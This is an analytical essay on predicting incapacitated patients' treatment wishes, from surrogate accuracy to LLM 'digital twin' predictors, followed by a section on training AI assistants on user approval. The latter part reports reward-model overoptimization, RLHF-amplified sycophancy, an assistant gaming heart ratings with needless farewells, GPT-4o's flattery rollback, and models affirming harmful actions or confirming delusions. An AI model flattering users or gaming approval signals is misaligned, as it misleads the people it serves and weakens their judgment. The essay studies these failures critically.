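To test how well relatives know what a patient would want, researchers ask the patient which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, separately ask the relative to predict the patient's answers, and count how often the two match. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a systematic review of 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy,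 about 68%, comes from these studies. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment that the patient would need to stay alive, so many of the errors would have meant that a patient died or was kept alive on a machine against their wishes.

A score of 68% is also less impressive than it seems, because some correct predictions are luck. Suppose 70% of patients would refuse some treatment, and relatives who know nothing about the particular patient predict refusal 70% of the time. They would still be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Someone who predicted refusal for every patient would be right in 70%.

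Surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Asking doctors instead would probably make predictions worse, since several studies found doctors less accurate than relatives.

### Does it help to talk about it beforehand?

In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues discuss, surrogates who had talked with the patient about treatment were no more accurate than those who had not. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) report more mixed results in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. In the dementia research they reviewed, agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%.

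One trial of 14 patient-surrogate pairs produced both extremes of accuracy. Surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia all predicted correctly, but only a third of those who heard a verbal description did. The trial is far too small to show how large the effect is, but it suggests that one reason relatives go wrong may be that they and the patient are imagining different illnesses.

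In a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. That would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 74%. An earlier study of 50 pairs also found a benefit. But in a much larger study of 2,750 pairs, discussion was associated with less uncertainty among surrogates but not with fewer errors.

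These findings may be compatible, because conversations differ. If Tomas once said over lunch that he never wanted to be a vegetable, Ana knows little about whether he would accept two weeks on a ventilator for a one-in-five chance of going home. An hour discussing cases like that would tell her more. The discussions also may not have caused the better scores in the 1998 study, since families who discuss death in detail may understand one another well anyway. A 1997 study of 60 pairs is more useful on this point because the researchers arranged the discussion themselves. Surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the team predicted better than those who hadn't.

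Experience of serious illness may not help surrogates predict what a patient would want. In the 1998 study, surrogates who had dealt with life-sustaining treatment before had less than half other surrogates' odds of predicting correctly. Perhaps a surrogate who has watched someone die on a ventilator thinks of that death when predicting whether the patient would want a ventilator.

### Why relatives get it wrong

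A relative may not know what the patient wants, or may know and choose something else. To distinguish between the two, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships about a burdensome treatment that might save a life or leave the patient badly impaired. Participants said how high the chance of recovery would have to be for them to accept the treatment for themselves, what they thought their partner would say, and what they would choose on their partner's behalf.

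Participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they would, but they accepted treatment for the partner at lower odds of recovery than they expected the partner to accept. On average, someone who needed a 50% chance of recovery to accept treatment for themselves predicted that their partner would need about 48%, but chose treatment for the partner at about 43%. So even if their predictions had been perfect, their decisions would have leaned towards keeping the partner alive. The gap between predictions and decisions was smaller among older participants, but having discussed the subject made no difference to it.

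The researchers did not question the partners, so their results can't show whether participants were projecting their own wishes or had married people like themselves. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, could check this because they questioned both members of 90 family pairs. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and 0.42 with the relative's. When the researchers adjusted for similarity between the two people's own views, the correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26. Participants nonetheless rated their confidence in deciding for the relative at 3.35 out of 4.

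Participants also predicted whether their relative would find certain outcomes "acceptable" or "unacceptable", or be "unsure". One such outcome was living in a nursing home until death. Siblings were right 67% of the time, spouses 55%, and parents and children 35%, when random guessing would have scored 33%. There were only 30 pairs of each kind, and most participants were young and healthy, so the ranking of siblings above spouses may not hold elsewhere. But the law often prefers spouses and children as decision-makers, and these results are at least a reason not to assume that they know best.

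Projection can be reasonable, because if Ana and her father have similar values, her own wishes are some evidence of his. Her mistake is giving this evidence too much weight, particularly when she has other evidence that he would disagree with her.

Many relatives also put the patient's well-being ahead of the patient's preferences. When researchers asked 362 people deciding for older hospital patients which principle mattered most, about 78% chose one concerning the patient's well-being. People who aren't related to the patient do the same. CU Anschutz's *How do surrogates make treatment decisions for patients with dementia* describes a national survey in which respondents tended to favour comfort care for a patient with dementia even when the patient's directive asked for life-extending treatment. They leaned towards extending life for patients without dementia, even when the directive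 asked for comfort.

These people are making mistakes by the test of substituted judgment, but they may not be by the best-interests standard. Surrogates often don't separate the two. In Batteux and colleagues' interviews with older couples, partners overwhelmingly said they followed the other's wishes, but they also described using their own way of deciding and weighing their own interests along with their partner's. If Ana asks for the ventilator, she may not know whether she is reporting her father's wish, judging what is good for him or putting off losing him.

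### A rule that has never met the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule based on what most people want could predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. They built the rule from opinion surveys of Americans. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. In others, many people wanted life-saving treatment if it offered even a 1% chance of leaving them in a condition they could accept.

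The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. If the chance is lower, it predicts that the patient would refuse. If Tomas's doctors thought he had a 5% chance of recovering those abilities after his stroke, the rule would predict that he wants the ventilator. If they thought the chance was 0.5%, it would predict that he doesn't. It would make the same predictions for any other patient with those odds.

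The researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. Many of the scenarios gave no odds and described the outlook only in words, such as recovery being "unlikely". In those cases, the rule predicted refusal if the outlook sounded bad and acceptance if it sounded good. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

Surrogates had scored only 68% in the full review, so the scenarios in this comparison were probably easier. Shalowitz and colleagues had to leave out scenarios that did not involve saving a life, left the likely outcome vague, or described a condition with no survey data. Those that remained mostly concerned the patient's current health, or things the public knows about, such as comas and resuscitation. People tend to agree about these, so a rule that follows the majority does well on them. If 55%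 of people would accept life in a wheelchair with severe memory loss and 45% would not, such a rule can score at most 55%, while a daughter who knows her father might do much better.

The result therefore does not show that relatives are useless. Relatives and the rule can also be right equally often but wrong about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, such as a devout man who would want treatment even in a permanent coma, and his family may well know this about him. If the rule's errors and the relatives' errors were independent, the two would agree in 66% of cases and be right in 93% of those. The true figure is probably lower than 93%, since some cases are hard for both. But if Ana and the rule disagree, she at least has a reason to ask herself what she knows about her father that makes him unusual.

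### From a rule to a digital twin

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences, and a statistical model would use the results to predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, religion and education. The prediction could be something for doctors and relatives to discuss, a default that a relative could reject, or a stronger default that would stand unless there were compelling evidence against it.

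According to Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 78.9% of 1,169 respondents to one survey would want doctors to use such a predictor if an accident left them unable to decide. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were also in favour. Some of the opponents thought that surrogates should not try to match the patient's preferences.

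Critics object that it is disrespectful to decide whether Tomas lives by looking up what other retired men of his education want, even if the answer is usually right. The *personalised* patient preference predictor is a response to this objection. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). A large language model would be fine-tuned, or trained further, on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, interviews and questionnaire answers, so that the text it produces resembles the patient's own. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" whether the patient would want a ventilator.

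### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails regardless of what the patient has written. If the writings contain good evidence of what the patient would want, the family and doctors should read that evidence and don't need a model to imitate the patient. If they contain none, the model relies on patterns it learned from other people's writing. It then has the same fault as the statistical predictor but is more misleading, because its answer seems to come from the patient.

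The argument uses the case of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. A month earlier, she had messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages would probably predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, which shows that she said this recently, to someone she trusted, in a serious conversation. Fine-tuning discards most of that context. If Alice had never written about illness, the model would still give an answer, and it would be hard to tell that the answer wasn't based on anything she had written about it.

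Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Lately she has told a friend that she has doubts, while repeating the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. The model is likely to reproduce the view that appears more often in its training data, which is the one she was abandoning.

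Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant passages in the patient's writings, both for and against treatment, and quotes them exactly, with dates and sources. The family and doctors would then weigh them. But searching Alice's messages could reveal an affair, for instance, or something a friend told her in confidence. The family would also still have to decide, a burden some hoped a predictor would lighten.

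The dilemma is convincing when the evidence is something a person can quote, but evidence can also be scattered across many passages. Suppose Tomas never wrote about ventilators, but in forty years of letters he described changing doctors twice because they ordered him about, discharging himself from hospital after a hernia operation, and sitting with his wife every day of an illness that he thought had gone on too long. No single passage settles what he would want, and a search for "life support" might find none of them. A friend who had read all the letters could still form a reasonable opinion, and a model might be able to as well.

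Marchegiani could reply that the model would rely on correlations from the general population, such as a tendency for people who discharge themselves to refuse ventilators. But Ana also relies on what she knows about people in general when she infers from her father's impatience with doctors that he would hate intensive care. If it is legitimate for her to do this, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be for a model. The stronger objection is that Ana can explain her reasoning, while a fine-tuned model can't reliably show which letters its answer came from.

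### The case for building one anyway

Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, in reply to earlier critics, but much of it applies to the same dispute. They argue that a predictor should be compared with existing surrogates, since nobody can offer certainty. Some patients have no relatives, and others have relatives who haven't seen them for years, whereas a model could include what the patient wrote last month. Even a model only as accurate as a relative might relieve Ana of feeling that the decision was entirely hers. They don't want doctors to rely on the model alone.

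They also answer the complaint that a model can't understand a patient's reasons by saying that it could cite some. For example, it might find a 1990 email in which the patient, upset by a friend's father's stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The family could then decide how much weight to give an old email. This is close to what Marchegiani wants from a search tool, if the predictor has to produce the email. The two proposals differ much more if it only has to produce a sentence that sounds like a reason.

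Earp and colleagues say that whether the model would fall back on other people's views depends on how developers train it, and that the only way to find out is to build one. That is a fair reason to do the research, but it gives Ana no reason to rely on such a model yet. By their own account, they have not finished and tested a detailed prototype.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a Swiss study, came closest to testing the personalised predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Two of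 the researchers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor. The models learned from survey answers, so the result is little evidence of what a predictor could learn from a lifetime of emails.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave the language model GPT-4 some of a person's choices between hypothetical treatments and had it predict the rest. It predicted about 70% of them correctly. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may predict more accurately from the same answers.

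Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study outside medicine in which a model used long interviews with people to predict their answers to questions about attitudes and values. It matched their answers about 85% as accurately as they did themselves when asked again two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that this model could draw on the interview text directly, whereas a fine-tuned model would have to rely on what it had learned in training, and that years of messages would not fit into a model's input. The input limit matters less now that models can process the equivalent of several books at once. But a model given the messages directly can also quote them, which again favours Marchegiani's kind of tool.

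Relatives score about 68%, a crude rule matches them on easy questions, and the newer models score about 70% on questions that differ from both sets. These scores are too close, and the tests too different, to rank the methods. Changing the scenarios alone raised surrogates' accuracy from 68% to 78%. A developer could raise a predictor's score by adding questions about permanent comas without making it more useful to a family facing a difficult choice.

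### What a perfect score would mean

Each of these tests compares a prediction with an answer to a hypothetical question, and most of the people answering were not yet in the condition described. Researchers have little alternative, because an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and neither can one who has died because doctors followed it. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before the illness. They suggest also studying people who are about to lose capacity, to compare what those people say shortly beforehand with predictions made from earlier data.

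*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the substituted judgment standard into a question about what the patient would decide in the present circumstances, if able, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A questionnaire that Tomas filled in at 75 is evidence of what he would decide now, but not the same as that decision, because he was answering about circumstances he had to imagine. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not support the moral claim, which Dworkin and his critics debated in Margo's case.

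Asking about imagined circumstances would matter less if people's preferences stayed the same when they faced real ones. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research as indicating that only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable. In the review behind that figure, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable data. They judged the studies too varied to combine into a single estimate, and they did not conclude that 30% of preferences change unpredictably. Preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it, and seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older people without serious illness. This last difference complicates prediction,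 because healthy older people are the most likely to fill in questionnaires in advance.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found much more change. In ten of its 25 studies, all published since 2014, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Part of the difference from the older review comes from counting patients who ever changed, which makes change look more common the more often researchers ask. If a patient has a 10% chance of changing their answer between one interview and the next, 10% of patients will have changed at least once after two interviews and 47% after seven. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing.

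Some of these changes are predictable. Murali and colleagues found that preferences often changed after a change in health, mood or understanding of the illness. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Some preferences are also much steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people reported how important various aims were to them over 24 weeks. The importance of being comfortable was stable in 86% of them, but the importance of extending life, which is mostly what a decision about a ventilator concerns, was stable in only 61%.

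Suppose 30% of patients would now reverse their earlier answer to a yes-or-no question about treatment. A predictor that reproduced every earlier answer would then match only 70% of patients' present preferences. If a predictor is right about 68% of the earlier answers, and its errors are unrelated to who changes their mind, it matches present preferences in 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 57% of cases. The second term covers patients whose earlier answer it got wrong but who have since changed their mind. Raising accuracy on the earlier answers from 68% to 100% would therefore raise accuracy on present preferences by only 13 percentage points.

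Even if no one ever changed their mind, a predictor would have to copy people's mistakes to get a perfect score. A predictor that allowed for Tomas's limited experience of dementia might predict that he would accept antibiotics if he turned out to be content. The test would count that as an error because he had answered "no". Developers who keep whichever version scores highest will therefore tend to discard any version that corrects for ignorance, and they will probably take the higher score as progress.

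### Asking while there is time

Funer and Hempeler think enthusiasm for prediction distracts from getting people to say what they want. A directive is better evidence than an inference, and they add, following Buchanan and Brock, that it is also a decision. A model's prediction that Tomas would refuse treatment is not a decision Tomas has made. Marchegiani agrees that directives are the best way to respect a patient's autonomy, and so do the defenders of the personalised predictor.

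Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion of using a predictor to draft a directive while the person can still correct it. If the draft said that Tomas would refuse a ventilator, he could change it to say that he would accept one for a fortnight. This answers much of Marchegiani's objection, since Tomas can reject anything in the draft that reflects other people's preferences rather than his own. The risk, which Ana already knows from her own conversations with him, is that a tired man may approve a well-written page because it is in front of him. Nobody will then be able to tell his wishes from the model's predictions.

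The draft would also go out of date. Murali and colleagues recommend using care planning to prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and relying less on choices recorded years before. For Ana, this means asking her father again after each hospital stay and writing down his reasons as well as his answers.

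## What happens when AI systems are trained on users' approval

The developers of an AI assistant can't go back and ask millions of users again, as Ana can with her father, so they collect ratings of its replies and train it to produce replies that people rate highly. The assistant then makes decisions for users, at least about what to tell them, and approval serves as the proxy for their interests.

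Suppose Ana, worn out after a bad week, asks an assistant whether she was right to stop her father's card games. The assistant could reply that she is a devoted daughter who did the right thing, or that flu was a real danger but Tomas should have had a say. Ana would probably rate the first reply higher, though the second might do her more good.

### From a rating to a training target

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains ChatGPT. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Then they have it answer prompts, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People can't score every answer, so many scores come from a second model, called a reward model.

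To build a reward model, developers show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and developers adjust it until the numbers fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reply whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time. So if 73% of raters choose the comforting answer to Ana's question, its reward should be 1 higher than the other answer's.

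Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(s·r), where r is the reply's reward and s is how strongly the developers train for reward. Suppose the assistant would originally have given Ana the comforting reply 30% of the time and the other reply 70% of the time. The comforting reply rises to 54% with s = 1, 90% with s = 3 and 98% with s = 5. At s = 5, Ana would almost never see the other reply, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it.

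This process can fail if the reward model is wrong about which reply people would choose, or if people choose a reply that isn't good for them.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the first kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised replies against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one that the small model scores highest.

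As n grew, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the original model's usual ones. (For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.) If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best of 10 replies would have a gold score of 0.83 and the best of 150 a score of 1. The best of 60,000 would score only 0.66, although the small reward model would rate it highest of all. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

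When Ana chose among a hundred care arrangements and her father's errors were normally distributed, searching harder always helped him. The same would hold for reward models if random noise were the only problem, so the fall in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal effects. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the training pairs, the reward model will reward length, and strong optimisation will produce answers far longer than any in those pairs. The researchers had seen models do this in other experiments.

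Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the distance the developers allow the model to move (the equivalent of d²). The best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Increasing K faster than log M therefore brings no benefit and risks a decline. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the safe distance also doubles, but the achievable improvement rises by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

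Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of people, and in both experiments the model's choices were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since real raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. More data doesn't help with that, because a reward model that had learned Ana's preferences perfectly would still give the comforting reply the higher reward.

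### When approval rewards agreement

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it affirms users' beliefs or actions even when the facts or good judgment are against them. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on comparisons between replies makes sycophancy more common. With light training, agreement with a user's false belief increases if replies that agree receive a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. With heavier training, the few replies with the highest rewards have more influence and can reverse this result.

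Light training can make agreement rarer even when raters choose the agreeing reply most of the time. Suppose one agreeing reply is compared with ten different corrections. It wins 60% of comparisons with nine of them but only 1% with the tenth, which is exceptionally clear and kind, so it wins 54% overall. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead in reward of only 0.41, and a 1% win rate to a deficit of 4.60. The tenth correction therefore raises the corrections' average reward slightly above that of the agreeing reply, and light training then makes agreement rarer.

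To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and correction more common on the rest.

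On questions of fact, where raters can often recognise a good correction, training on approval more often pushes answers towards the truth than towards flattery. The results may not carry over to questions like Ana's about the card games, which have no answer that a rater could look up.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A hired rater with no stake in the card games might notice that nobody had consulted Tomas. But Ana stopped the games because she thought it was right, so a reply that agrees with her will also seem more accurate to her. The conjecture is untested, but it matters because companies increasingly have ratings from users themselves, through the thumbs-up and heart buttons beside each reply.

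### Hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained an assistant on such ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to attract hearts, the reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in how often users gave hearts.

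Meta then trained three versions of the assistant, each giving a different weight to hearts alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further under the larger weight. Those scores came from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgments, so they are proxies too. But because the versions were otherwise trained identically, the test is unusually direct evidence that training for one kind of approval can reduce another measure of benefit.

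When the researchers trained the assistant too strongly to earn hearts, it also began adding needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so a warm goodbye is a sign that the user is satisfied. Adding a goodbye to an unhelpful answer earns hearts without improving the answer. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Ana did the same thing when she talked up outings at breakfast because outings had gone well when Tomas asked for them. The reward model had predicted the hearts correctly, so more accurate predictions would not have prevented the farewells.

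OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

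Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when user tests look good.

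This account is good evidence that a flattering model can pass a test of whether users like it. It is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, since OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also did not measure how the replies affected the people who received them.

### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied those effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but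 the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the actions 47% of the time.

Newer models may flatter less. The comparison also doesn't show why the tested models flattered, because the researchers did not test each model before and after training on approval. Some of the difference could come from the text the models first learned from, or from developers' instructions to be supportive.

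The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or criticised their actions.

| Change after affirming replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
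|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. If Ana had discussed the card games with such an assistant, she would probably have come away more certain that she was right, less inclined to apologise to Tomas, and pleased with the advice.

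Whether this is bad for people depends on who was right. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be at fault, so becoming more certain was a mistake by that standard. Nobody judged the real conflicts independently. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and an assistant that told them so would have been correct. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they later made up with a friend.

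The experiments also had no neutral condition. If people who heard criticism became more apologetic than they would have been with no advice, part of the difference comes from the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared affirming AI with a neutral version that set out several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming version did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with the neutral version. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that their figures overstate the effect of flattery alone.

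Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming AI felt better understood by it and found it more helpful. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

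People's stated preferences had been different. When the researchers asked another group what support they wanted and from whom, people in that group said emotional support mattered far more from someone close to them than from an AI. Developers who relied on these answers would build a different assistant from developers who relied on the version people chose after trying it.

### A month with a friendly machine

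A rating collected after one conversation can't show whether people will feel the same after twenty. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal workings of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, and randomly assigned participants to them. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and tried to build a relationship with the user. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

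After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging than before and the others more so. A company that tested both for only a day would have overestimated the lasting advantage of the relationship-seeking versions by nearly a factor of three.

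Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher when asked how sad they were when the conversations ended each week, and the gap widened over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. This looks like wanting without liking, although participants still liked the friendly versions somewhat more than the cold ones at the end. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Random variation in the ratings would put some people in that group anyway, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

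People most liked, and became most attached to, an AI that was moderately rather than extremely relationship-seeking. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level. Developers who train on approval would therefore probably end up near the level that produces the most attachment, rather than with an absurdly clingy assistant, because people also rate that level highest.

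The researchers measured loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after the month. The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People felt slightly better straight after talking to them, but that effect shrank over the weeks. The trial lasted only four weeks and the participants were ordinary adults, so it can't rule out lasting harm or benefit, particularly for people who are isolated or ill. People who discussed personal problems every day ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than the group who had only one conversation. Talking about politics may have been mildly good for people, or the two groups may have differed to begin with, since the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

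Participants also rated how helpful each conversation had been, and they rated the relationship-seeking versions no higher than the others on the first day or the last. Training only on answers to "How engaging was this?" would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions, unlike training on answers to "How helpful was this?" Both questions measure the user's approval and take equally long to answer, but the second was the better proxy for lasting benefit in this trial.

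Asking users about helpfulness is not enough. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which varied whether the AI agreed with people, participants did rate the affirming AI as more helpful. Kirk and colleagues instead varied how warm the AI was. People can apparently tell that a joke or a kind word hasn't helped them decide anything. Agreement is harder to discount, because anyone who has just become surer that they were right will naturally think the advice was good. Ana might give a chatty assistant a low mark for helpfulness and a flattering one a high mark.

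### Approval for handing over a decision

All these experiments assigned people to an AI that researchers had designed for the purpose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million everyday conversations between people and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. They could seldom tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. A language model rated that potential in each relevant conversation from none to severe, and its ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's.

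Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people that they were right to believe they were being followed. In others, it wrote all of someone's messages to a romantic partner, and the person appeared to send them unaltered.

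The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had above-average approval. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and they rated whole conversations, so it is impossible to tell what they would have thought of a more cautious reply at the crucial moment. But approval should have been lower if users had noticed the problem and minded it.

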